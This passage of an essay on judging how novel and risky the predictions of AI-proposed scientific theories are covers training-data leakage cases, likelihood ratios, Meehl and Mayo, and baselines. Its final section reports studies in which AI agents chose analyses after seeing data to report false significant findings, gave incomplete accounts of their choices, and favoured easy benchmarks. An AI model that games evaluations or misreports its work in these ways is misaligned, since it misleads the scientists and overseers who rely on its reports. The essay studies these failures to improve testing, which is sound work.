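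A larger test used ESM-2, a model trained on tens of millions of protein sequences collected up to 2021. The researchers took 300 proteins that were added to a database in 2026, hid 15 per cent of each sequence and had the model predict the hidden parts. The median score for its 5,583 correct predictions was 0.17. Most new proteins are related to old ones, so proteins added five years later were still close to the model's training data.

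Pizzochero and Ratti concluded that machine-learning models never make pure predictions and that most of their successes are much closer to accommodation than to prediction. This follows partly from their definitions, because a pure prediction would have to share no pattern with the training data, and they said that getting it right would be luck. Their score is also rough. It was almost the same for unseen images from the first hospital as for images from the second, although their argument depends on a difference between the two.

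Their conclusion also concerns a model's direct outputs, and they treated theories differently. General relativity had to satisfy principles that did not come from the data about starlight, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and these principles determined part of what it implied about light. An AI-proposed theory could earn credit in the same way if its prediction follows from its core. If the language model recognised a familiar pattern and wrote the derivation afterwards, the prediction is much more like the network's answer about another image of the same cancer. One way to tell these cases apart is to compare readers who have the core with readers who don't, as described earlier.

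### The Imperial College result

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. One of its first trials involved José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London, who study small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by packing themselves into protein shells. They wanted to know how one family of these elements had reached so many bacterial species. After years of work, they found that the elements make their own shells but take tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which cells a particle can enter, so an element that uses tails from different viruses can reach different species.

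The team had not published this answer when it asked the co-scientist the question. Within two days, the system returned a ranked list of hypotheses, and the top one was essentially the team's own. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He and his colleagues described the trial in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025).

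*New Scientist* then reported that much of the answer had already been published. In a 2023 paper, the team had shown that these elements steal tails from viruses, and the researchers had given the system that paper along with the question. At the time of the paper, they still thought that an element could only take tails from a virus infecting the same cell, so the idea that it could take them from viruses of other species was new. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

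The result therefore had temporal novelty to the public, but the system already had most of the information it needed to reach it. Anyone who knows that the elements borrow tails, and that tails determine which cells they can enter, is fairly close to the answer once asked how the elements reach so many species. The final step still deserves some credit because the experts had at first assumed something else, but it deserves far less than a prediction made without that information would.

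Another weakness of the trial as a test of novelty is that the people who wrote the question knew the answer. They may have unintentionally included only the background that turned out to matter. Leaving out every false lead would make the question much easier than the one the laboratory originally faced.

### The enzyme system

Everybody agrees on which paper the system received in the Imperial College case. A dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to resolve because it concerns what a system might have learned from its users. The AI company Anthropic announced that its language model, Claude, had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

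The search covered reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours examining public sequence data and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. In one, an agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA units next to the enzyme's gene. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that each unit is about 200 letters long and describes a partner gene. The enzyme itself was already known, as Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, so the claim to novelty rests on the repeats and the adjacent partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

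Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that the agent searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions before passing the find to human scientists. But within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. By his account in The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access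 to those conversations.

In a CNN report that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work. He said information about his research might have reached the model in training, but he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out in the same report that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

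Both groups may also have found the pattern independently. Anthropic says its AI located the data, from a 2022 experiment, by itself, and Mestre says his group had analysed the same data. If both had access to the data, they could have reached the same result without any leak.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA. In their session transcripts, Claude reads the sequence directly and remarks on the unusual repetition, and they trace this to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This makes pure recall less likely, but training could still have made the model more inclined to consider this pattern important. The evidence also comes from the company that stands to gain from the claim.

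A second overlap followed in November, when Anthropic reported that Claude had helped to find bacterial and viral versions of vaults, hollow protein structures common in animal cells. Mestre said he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble, and called the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence, according to another Russian-language report, *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Two coincidences are more troubling than one, but according to the same report, scientists had already found similar gene sequences in simple organisms, so other groups also had reason to look there.

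Nobody outside Anthropic can currently decide between these explanations. Suppose the system had instead offered a theory predicting that certain viruses carry a row of repeats beside this enzyme. A laboratory could have confirmed it, and a literature search would have found no earlier report. The tester would still not know whether the system had predicted the result or learned it from a doctoral student's draft.

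### Four ways to check, from strongest to weakest

The safest choice is a measurement nobody has made, because its result can't be in the training data, a user's draft or the mind of the person writing the prompt. Sequencing lineage L seems to qualify, but public databases hold enormous amounts of DNA from unidentified organisms in soil and seawater, and some of it may come from L. A system with access to these databases could have found the four genes in order on an unlabelled fragment and presented that arrangement as a prediction, so the tester should search the databases for it first. The ESM-2 experiment suggests also checking for close relatives of L, because if they are already in the databases, L's genome may be new but not very surprising.

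Unpublished results are the next best, and are much quicker to use because a laboratory already has the answer. Their value depends on how well the laboratory has kept them secret. Researchers mention their findings in talks, grant applications and emails, and many now discuss them with AI models. The laboratory should confirm in writing that nobody has entered the result into an AI model, and should deposit a sealed copy before anyone gives the system the question. Somebody who doesn't know the answer should write the question and choose the background papers. The Imperial College trial would have been more convincing with that precaution, although the 2023 paper would still have revealed much of the answer.

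A tester can also use results that scientists published after the system's training ended. These are plentiful and easy to obtain, and backtesting relies on them. But a result is often available well before its publication date. A paper may have appeared as a preprint a year earlier, and its authors may have presented the main finding at a conference before that. The tester also has to keep the system off the internet, since a single web search can supply the answer. Even if the system had no access to a result, that result may follow so closely from earlier papers that the system only had to continue a trend.

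A literature search is the weakest check, because it can refute a claim of novelty but can't establish one. Claude's search found no earlier account of the repeats, but it could not have found one in Mestre's dissertation, which was still unpublished. The tester should still search for every prediction, including in other languages and under other names. A search takes little effort, and a single earlier report can make an experiment unnecessary. Somebody other than the system should do the search, since the system has an incentive to find nothing.

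## Estimating how risky a prediction is

A novel prediction can still carry little risk. Nobody has sequenced lineage L, so the prediction that its chromosome carries genes for copying DNA is just as novel as the prediction about the four membrane genes. But every bacterium has genes for copying DNA, so researchers who found them in L would learn nothing about the vanished partner. To measure the risk, the tester has to estimate how probable the result would be if the theory were false. This estimate also helps determine how much a success should count.

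### The likelihood ratio

Let T be the theory and E the predicted result. The tester needs P(E | T), the probability of the result if the theory is true, and P(E | not T), its probability if the theory is false. The lower P(E | not T) is, the riskier the prediction. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

The odds of a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. With odds, Bayes' theorem takes a single multiplication:

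odds after the result = LR × odds before the result

Suppose the tester gives the membrane theory a probability of 5 per cent before any test (all the figures in this example are invented). Its odds are then 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If the theory is true, the tester expects to find the predicted gene order in L with a probability of 0.8, since the order may have changed over time or the system may have picked the wrong relative. If the theory is false, the probability is 0.05. A success then gives:

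LR = 0.8 / 0.05 = 16

odds = 16 × 1/19 = 16/19

probability = 16 / (16 + 19) ≈ 46 per cent

For a failure, the tester uses the probabilities of not finding the order, which are 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.95 if it is false:

LR = 0.2 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

odds ≈ 0.21 × 1/19 ≈ 0.011

probability ≈ 1 per cent

Now take the safe prediction that a certain membrane protein resembles a bacterial one. It has a probability of 0.95 if the theory is true and 0.90 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. Ten successes in a row give:

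LR = (0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72

odds ≈ 1.72 × 1/19 ≈ 0.09

probability ≈ 8 per cent

It would take about 51 such successes in a row to support the theory as much as the gene order does in one test.

Multiplying the ten ratios assumes that the results are independent once the tester knows whether the theory is true, so that finding one protein that resembles a bacterial protein would not help them predict the result for the next. Real proteins would often violate this assumption. If all ten belong to one family and came from the same source, the first success almost guarantees the other nine, and the theory's probability would stay close to 5 per cent.

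Testers will disagree about the starting probability. A tester who thinks the system could have produced fifty equally good accounts might start at 2 per cent, and the same successful test would raise the theory's probability to 25 per cent. Both testers can still agree that the likelihood ratio is 16.

### Meehl's demand for precise predictions

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Paul Meehl (1978) used an imaginary theory of the weather to illustrate what makes a prediction risky. If the theory predicts that it will rain at some point next April, nobody will be impressed when it does. Predicting that April will be wetter than May is hardly better. If the theory correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, people may take some notice but will probably put it down to luck. They will be seriously interested if it correctly predicts which seven days, and more so if it also predicts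 each day's rainfall.

Someone who knew only that it would rain on seven days out of thirty would have about one chance in two million of naming those days at random, because there are 2,035,800 ways to choose them. Rain tends to come in spells, so a sensible guesser would have better odds, but still very poor ones. Meehl pointed out that Popper and the Bayesians agree about such cases, because both want the result to be improbable beforehand.

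Most predictions in the psychology that Meehl criticised were like the one about April and May. Researchers predicted only that one group would score higher than another, or that two traits would be correlated. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) worked out how often a worthless theory would pass such a test. He started from the observation that nearly everything in the social sciences correlates with everything else, which he called the crud factor. In 1966, 57,000 Minnesota high-school students answered a questionnaire about their families, schools, hobbies and plans. When Meehl and his colleague David Lykken compared 15 of the variables, all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relationship.

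Meehl then imagined a psychologist who draws a theory from one pot and two variables from another, and claims for no reason that the theory predicts a positive correlation between them. He assumed an average correlation of 0.30 and two groups of 37 people, which he considered typical of published studies. A study of that size would detect a difference about 64 per cent of the time, and half of those differences would go in the predicted direction by chance. The worthless theory would therefore succeed about one time in three, whereas researchers usually assumed that a false theory would pass only one time in twenty.

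That mistake has a large effect on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a true theory would pass 64 per cent of the time. If a researcher believes a false one would pass one time in twenty, the ratio is 0.64/0.05, or about 13, and a success raises the theory's probability from 5 to 40 per cent. On Meehl's figures, a false theory would pass 32 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 0.64/0.32 = 2 and the probability rises to only about 10 per cent.

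Larger samples do not solve this. Serlin and Lapsley's *Rationality in Psychological Research* describes the resulting paradox that greater precision weakens tests of theories in psychology but strengthens them in physics. In a huge sample, the arbitrary prediction would succeed half of the time instead of a third, so it is less risky by Meehl's standard. A Bayesian would see the change differently, because a true theory would now pass nearly every time. The ratio for a success therefore stays at 2, while a failure counts much more heavily against the theory. This makes the larger sample worth having, but no sample can raise the ratio for a success above 2 if the prediction only gives a direction.

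Meehl limited his argument to correlations between characteristics people already have when they enter a study. In a randomised experiment, the effect that an arbitrary prediction describes may well not exist, and such predictions would then fail more often. Even so, a tester of AI-proposed theories should watch for predictions that give only the direction of an effect. Jansen and colleagues had Theorizer write laws that could take the form "A increases B", and such a law has a good chance of being right by accident.

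A theory has to specify an amount to get a higher ratio. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains that Meehl judged a predicted amount against the range of values that were plausible beforehand, which he called the *Spielraum*. Suppose membrane proteins of some kind match their bacterial relatives at 20 to 70 per cent of their positions, and the theory predicts a match of 60 to 65 per cent. The prediction covers a tenth of the plausible range, so P(E | not T) would be about 0.1 if all values were equally likely. They seldom are, so the tester should check where known proteins cluster.

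An AI system can attach a figure to any prediction, whether or not the theory implies one. If it makes up a precise figure because the tester asked for precision, the accuracy of that figure is not evidence for or against the theory's core. Comparing readers with and without the core, as described earlier, can help show whether the figure comes from the theory.

### Mayo's severity

Popper thought that general relativity would have been refuted if the 1919 eclipse had definitely shown no shift in the stars' positions. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2015), in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, replied that scientists would have blamed the difficulty of measuring such a small effect, and would have been right to. A change of focus blurred one set of plates from the expedition to Sobral in Brazil so badly that nobody could estimate their error properly. If all the plates had been like that, the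 astronomers would have reported no shift even if Einstein was correct.

Mayo judges a test by its severity, meaning how likely it was to expose an error. A result is good evidence for a claim if it agrees with the claim and the test would probably have produced a different result if the claim were false. She applies the same rule to evidence against a theory. Blurred photographic plates would probably show no shift in the stars' positions whether or not starlight bends, so they are poor evidence that it doesn't.

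This put Mayo at odds with Meehl, who had complained about researchers who welcome a successful prediction but don't necessarily give up the theory when a prediction fails. He compared them to somebody playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo thought his complaint confused two questions, since a test can be good at confirming an effect and bad at ruling it out.

Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. Suppose gene order seldom survives for two billion years, so L has only a 0.2 probability of keeping it even if the membrane theory is true. If P(E | not T) is still 0.05, a success has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the theory's probability from 5 to 17 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to about 4 per cent. Declaring a low P(E | T) in advance therefore limits the damage from a failure, but the system gives up most of the credit for a success. The tester should record P(E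 | T) in the submission, because otherwise the system could claim it was 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure.

Mayo and the Bayesians disagree about what a successful test establishes. Her account doesn't assign the theory a probability, so it doesn't need the starting figure of 5 per cent, which for an AI-proposed theory is largely a guess. It also requires the tester to ask which errors the test could have exposed. If the genes were missing or in another order, sequencing L would almost certainly reveal it. But sequencing would not reveal whether the genes had instead travelled the opposite way, from an early complex cell to an ancestor of L, because L would carry the same genes in the same order either way. On Mayo's account, a success would therefore be strong evidence about L's chromosome and much weaker evidence about the vanished partner.

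This disagreement rarely affects which test to run. A Bayesian would also notice that the success had made a transfer in the opposite direction more probable, and would want to settle the direction next, perhaps by checking whether L's relatives carry older versions of the genes. The disagreement matters more when the tester reports the result, because "46 per cent" sounds much more exact than the guesses behind it. It would be better to publish the likelihood ratio with the errors the test could not have exposed, and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. Readers who agree with Meehl that every theory is probably false if taken literally can treat T as the claim that the theory is roughly right.

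### Finding the baseline

P(E | not T), the baseline, is harder to estimate than P(E | T), because "the theory is false" doesn't describe any one state of affairs. It covers every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of. If R₁, R₂, ... are the rivals, and exactly one of them is true when T is false, then

P(E | not T) = P(R₁ | not T) × P(E | R₁) + P(R₂ | not T) × P(E | R₂) + ...

For the membrane theory, the calculation might look like this:

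| Rival account of the genes | Probability if the theory is false | Probability of the order in L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| They came from the mitochondrion's ancestor | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.0120 |
| They came from many unrelated bacteria | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| They came from viruses | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| They evolved in complex cells, and an ancestor of L acquired them | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 |
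| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0495 |

The least probable rival contributes more than half of the baseline. A tester who overlooked it and spread its 5 per cent probability over the others would get a baseline of about 0.02 and a likelihood ratio of 39. A success would then seem to raise the theory's probability to 67 per cent. Working out the rivals is probably the best method, because the tester has to explain why the result would be surprising, but it makes a prediction look riskier than it is whenever the list omits a rival that also predicts the result.

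Base rates provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. If 30 of 1,000 sequenced bacterial lineages have the four genes in the predicted order, the first estimate of the baseline is 0.03. But if 6 of the 20 lineages most closely related to L have that order, using only those lineages gives an estimate of 0.3, and the tester has to decide which group is the better guide. The closest relatives are usually more informative, although 20 lineages give only a rough estimate.

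The scientific literature is a worse source of base rates. Jansen and colleagues warn that negative results often go unreported, which makes predictions appear to succeed more often than they do. In the comparison of psychology papers described earlier, nearly every first hypothesis in ordinary papers succeeded, but fewer than half of those in registered reports did. A tester who relied on the ordinary papers would conclude that almost every prediction in psychology is safe. Both kinds of paper also include predictions from true theories, and the tester only wants the success rate of predictions from false ones.

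Testers can also describe the planned test to experts who have not seen the theory and ask how likely each result is. An expert who has independently thought of something like the membrane theory will account for it in their forecast. With the figures above, that forecast would be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09 instead of 0.05. Using it as the baseline would make the tester somewhat too cautious.

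A more serious problem is that an expert may give a low forecast because they know little about the subject. A biologist who has never studied L's relatives may think the predicted order very unlikely when a specialist would expect it. The tester should therefore choose specialists and give them the relevant papers, but not the theory. Asking about a single gene order can also give the prediction away, because it suggests that somebody expects to find that order. Asking about several orders at once avoids this.

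Small errors in a low forecast greatly change how much a success supports the theory. If the baseline is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 80 and a success raises the theory's probability to 81 per cent instead of 46. An expert may be confident that a result is unlikely and still have no good way to choose between 0.01 and 0.05.

### Surprise in AutoDiscovery

A language model can make forecasts far more cheaply than experts can. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses such forecasts to decide what to investigate. Given a dataset but no research question, the system proposes hypotheses and writes programs to test them. It then measures how much each result shifts a language model's beliefs, and concentrates on lines of research that have produced large shifts.

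In the main experiments, the system asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis was true, then showed it the result and asked 30 more times. If the model answers "true" k times out of n before the result and m times out of n afterwards, its estimated beliefs are

before = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n)

The full method represents the model's beliefs before and after seeing the result as probability distributions and measures how far the second lies from the first. The result counts as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 0.5. For example, if the model answers "true" 24 times before the result and 3 times after it, its average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, which counts. If it answers "true" 9 times after the result, its average belief falls only to 0.55, and the system records no surprise even though 21 of the 30 later answers were "false". This happens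 because the formula weights the earlier and later answers equally.

On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods. Human raters with advanced degrees in technical subjects also found 67 per cent of its surprises surprising. When the search instead favoured hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, the figure was 11 per cent. This is a reason for testers to have a model predict the result rather than rate how surprising or risky a prediction seems. However, the raters came from a survey platform, and many may not have known the subject well enough to tell a surprising result from an unfamiliar one.

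This measure of surprise compares a model's beliefs before and after a result. It doesn't measure whether any theory made the result more probable than its rivals did. A result with a probability of 0.01 under the theory and under every rival is very surprising but has a likelihood ratio of 1. The direction of the surprise also matters. More of AutoDiscovery's surprises came from data contradicting hypotheses the model had believed than from data supporting hypotheses it had disbelieved. The contradictions may be valuable discoveries, but a theory that had predicted what the model believed would have failed.

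Surprise also depends on what evidence the model has been given. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured surprise again after showing a model up to 25 of the most similar earlier results from the same search. About 54 per cent of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones appeared, so the total fell by a little over a third. In small samples, human experts also judged that earlier results largely implied about 30 per cent of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25 per cent of 32 in social science. A tester who relied on the uninformed model's forecasts would have mistaken many fairly predictable results for risky ones.

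A tester could still use the first half of the procedure by giving a second model suitable background reading and asking it about a prediction many times without showing it the theory. But the share of "true" answers is a crude estimate of probability. If all 30 answers are "false", the formula gives 1/32, or about 3 per cent, whether the real chance is one in twenty or one in a million. It would be better to check the model's forecasts on similar questions whose answers the tester knows and the model doesn't, then ask it for a probability. The model should also come from a different company, if possible, because a model with the same training data as the proposing system may share its blind spots or have learned the result from the same leaked draft.

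### When the proposing system supplies the figure

The system that proposed the theory is the easiest source of a baseline, but also the one the tester should trust least. Even without any intent to mislead, a system that has just argued for one theory may describe its rivals poorly and underestimate how often they would give the same result. Jansen and colleagues' model overestimated how likely its more novel theories were to prove correct, so there is little reason to trust its estimates for the rivals.

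The system may also have taken the predicted gene order from close relatives of L. Suppose it found them in a database that the tester's experts have never searched. The experts set the baseline at 0.05, the system agrees, and the prediction succeeds. If the experts had known about the database, they might have set the baseline at 0.7, giving a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. Using 0.05, the tester raises the theory's probability from 5 to 46 per cent, when a baseline of 0.7 would justify less than 6 per cent.

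The tester can't learn this from the system's own baseline if the system skews it to help its theory pass, or from experts if they don't know about the database. The tester could instead give a second AI system the same databases and papers and ask it to make the strongest case that the result was to be expected even without the theory. If the second system finds the relatives of L, the tester can raise the baseline before paying for the test. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the second system may have looked in the wrong place.

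When the estimates still disagree, the tester should use the highest defensible one. With a baseline of 0.2, for example, finding the gene order would raise the probability of the membrane theory to only 17 per cent. This rule will sometimes give a true theory too little credit, but the system can compensate by proposing another prediction whose success would be harder to explain without the theory.

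## When the system chooses which predictions to expose

A system could derive hundreds of predictions from a theory and submit only a few. A tester may know exactly how risky each submitted prediction is without knowing what the system left out. The theory's record then depends on who chose the tests as well as on whether the theory is true, and a false theory can earn an excellent record if the system selects favorable tests.

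### How choosing can protect a false theory

The simplest way is to expose only safe predictions. In the membrane example, the system could submit a hundred claims that proteins resemble bacterial ones and leave out the prediction about gene order in lineage L. The resulting successes will impress a tester who counts them without working out the likelihood ratios, which would show that they deserve little weight.

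A system can get past the more careful tester by exposing predictions whose outcomes it already knows. Suppose a false theory yields 100 predictions about unsequenced bacteria, each with a probability of only 0.05 of coming true. On average, five will be right by luck. If the system can search a database of unlabelled DNA that the tester has never looked at, it can check all 100 and submit only those that match. If the predictions are independent, it will find at least five matches 56 per cent of the time. The tester would see five risky predictions, all correct, but not the 90 or more that failed. The baseline of 0.05 was right for each prediction before the system looked, but it doesn't apply to predictions chosen because they had come true.

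The system can do this without looking anything up. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), which concerns an AI agent that searches large collections of text for patterns in language, warns that the agent may drift towards phenomena it "knows" will yield results, because its training data includes the linguistics literature. It would then leave patterns that nobody has written about unexamined.

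A system can also expose predictions that rest on auxiliary assumptions rather than on the core. To derive the gene order in L, it has to assume that amoebae have kept the four membrane genes in their original order. From this assumption it can predict that ten amoebae nobody has sequenced will all carry the genes in that order. A biologist might well find this surprising, since gene order usually changes over such long periods. But if laboratories confirmed it in all ten, they would have shown only that the order is stable in amoebae, which could be true wherever the genes came from. The results alone wouldn't reveal this problem, but comparing readers who have the core with readers who don't, as described earlier, would reveal it before the test.

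A system can leave out risky predictions without intending to deceive anyone. When asked for a theory's most convincing predictions, it may list the ones it is most confident about, which will often be safe or already known. Training could strengthen this habit if developers reward the system whenever reviewers accept its theory, because the reward reinforces whatever the system tends to do before acceptance, including leaving out predictions that might fail. This could happen without the developers or the system noticing.

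### A case with twenty predictions

Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose a false theory has 20 predictions. Fifteen are safe and would each succeed with a probability of 0.9, while the other five are risky and would each succeed with a probability of 0.05. The tester can afford five tests and will accept the theory if all five succeed. If the system picks five safe predictions, the false theory passes with a probability of

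0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the tester instead draws five predictions at random from the full list, the draw may include some risky ones. With k risky predictions in the draw, the false theory passes with a probability of 0.05ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵏ. Weighting this by the chance of drawing k risky predictions gives

| Risky predictions in the draw | Chance of this draw | Chance that all five succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
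| 0 | 0.194 | 0.590 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 2 or more | 0.366 | under 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.129 |

So a random draw cuts the false theory's chance of passing from 59 to 13 per cent. Nearly nine-tenths of that 13 per cent comes from draws that contain no risky prediction.

The tester does far better by testing the five risky predictions. A true theory will sometimes fail such tests, because a laboratory may make a mistake or an auxiliary assumption may be wrong. If each would succeed with a probability of 0.8 under a true theory, only a third of true theories would get all five right. The tester should therefore ask for at least three successes. A theory whose risky predictions each succeed with probability p then passes with a probability of

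10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The probability that the false theory passes is about 0.0012 for p = 0.05, or roughly once in 860 attempts, and 0.94 for p = 0.8.

The next table compares the three procedures for a theory with an initial 5 per cent probability of being true. It assumes that, if the theory is true, each of its safe predictions has a 0.95 probability of succeeding.

| Choice of tests | Needed to pass | False theory passes | True theory passes | Probability of the theory after passing |
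|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system picks five safe predictions | 5 of 5 | 59% | 77% | 6% |
| Five drawn at random | 5 of 5 | 13% | 63% | 20% |
| The tester picks the five risky predictions | 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% | 98% |

A system with a true theory therefore has good reason to give up choosing which predictions are tested. If it picks its own tests, even a perfect record barely raises a sensible tester's confidence in the theory. But a system trained only to get its theories past an undiscerning reviewer would learn to keep that choice, because a false theory passes more than four times as often with five safe predictions as with a random draw.

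Like the earlier calculation with ten proteins, these figures assume that the results are independent of one another, given that the theory is true or given that it is false. If all five risky predictions concern L's chromosome, and some overlooked rival theory implies all of them, they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the false theory would pass one time in 20 instead of one in 860, and the tester would learn no more from five tests than from one. The tester should therefore prefer risky predictions that concern different organisms, can be tested by different methods and depend on different auxiliary assumptions.

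A false theory will also pass more often than the tester expects if the tester has underestimated the baselines. If each risky prediction would succeed with a probability of 0.2 under a false theory, that theory would pass about one time in 17.

### What AI systems do when they can choose

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI system derives predictions from its own theory and decides which to submit. The closest evidence comes from systems that chose which analysis of a dataset to report, which benchmark to use, or which guess to check.

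In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI agents data from a simulated trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any measured outcome. The trial had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the analysis.

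An analyst who fixed one analysis in advance would get a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, on about 5 per cent of such datasets. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding on 98 per cent of them, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 on 54 per cent. The instructions had told the agents to discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

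The analyses themselves were sound. The programs that Luna had written gave significant results only 4 to 6 per cent of the time when the researchers ran them on fresh data with no effects. The false findings came almost entirely from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. A tester who checked each of an AI system's predictions and found nothing wrong could be misled in the same way.

Gunsilius and colleagues also devised a correction, which relies on the fact that an AI agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. Let p be the p-value the agent reported. The corrected value is

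corrected p = λ × p

λ = P(agent chooses this analysis | the analysis gives a p-value of p or less) / P(agent chooses this analysis)

If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. λ is greater than 1 if the agent is more likely to choose the analysis when the result looks good.

To estimate λ, the researchers draw many smaller samples from the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They split the samples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, then rerun the agent from scratch on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

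In one application, they gave Luna survey data from 46 countries and asked it to write up its most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same analysis on six survey questions and reported the one with the clearest negative result, at p = 0.0123. In its log, it called the other five a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". When the researchers reran it on 1,000 random groups of 16 countries, it chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 groups where the result was at least as favourable, but in only 32 of the other 500. With no real effect, a p-value of 0.0123 or less should turn up 1.23 per cent of the time, so

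P(agent chooses this analysis) = 0.0123 × 79/500 + 0.9877 × 32/500 ≈ 0.065

λ = 0.158 / 0.065 ≈ 2.4

and the corrected p-value is about 0.03. The finding survived, but the agent's account of its own choice was wrong, or at least incomplete.

On the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98 to 5 per cent. But it took 640 reruns for each finding and missed many real effects. When the researchers built in an effect on employment that a test fixed in advance would detect 79 per cent of the time, the corrected test, using 240 reruns, detected it only half the time. The method also assumes that the agent truthfully reports which analysis it ran, and that it chooses in much the same way on small samples as on the full data. A tester who suspects a system of concealing things can't assume that its reports are truthful.

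The agents' own caution was not a reliable safeguard. Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300, but never submitted the adjusted p-value as the headline. Sonnet's behaviour also varied between settings. Given the data from a famous study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling finding, it declined to pick it, explaining that the smallest p-value from about 30 attempts would overstate the evidence. Its λ was almost exactly 1. But Sonnet also reported significant effects in 74 per cent of the trials that had none.

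These agents could see the results when they chose, so the experiment most resembles a system that exposes predictions whose outcomes it knows. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) also tested something closer to a preference for safe predictions. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Each system had to choose four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, from a list of 20. The researchers had invented the problems and scrambled the names, so the systems could judge a benchmark's difficulty only from the best earlier score listed beside it.

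Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and picked the first four benchmarks on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly across five difficulty levels when it saw no scores, with 18 per cent going to the easiest level. When it saw the scores, that share rose to 47 per cent. It may have taken high scores as a sign that a benchmark was well established, without looking for an easy one, but the choice would have made its papers look better in either case.

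In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which of several finished studies to develop or report. They collected sets of five studies ranked by how well the resulting models did in training and validation, then reversed the test scores so that the worst study appeared to have the best test result. Test scores should play no part in the choice, because they are meant to measure how a method performs on data that nobody used to select it. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst study 49 per cent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory did so 10 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. In both systems, the step that picks the winning study has access to the test scores.

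The experiment that comes closest to a system testing its own theory used a much simpler task. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 psychology study in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" will often propose 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits, but it also fits the actual rule, which was "any increasing numbers". Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that triple fits the actual rule but not the guess.

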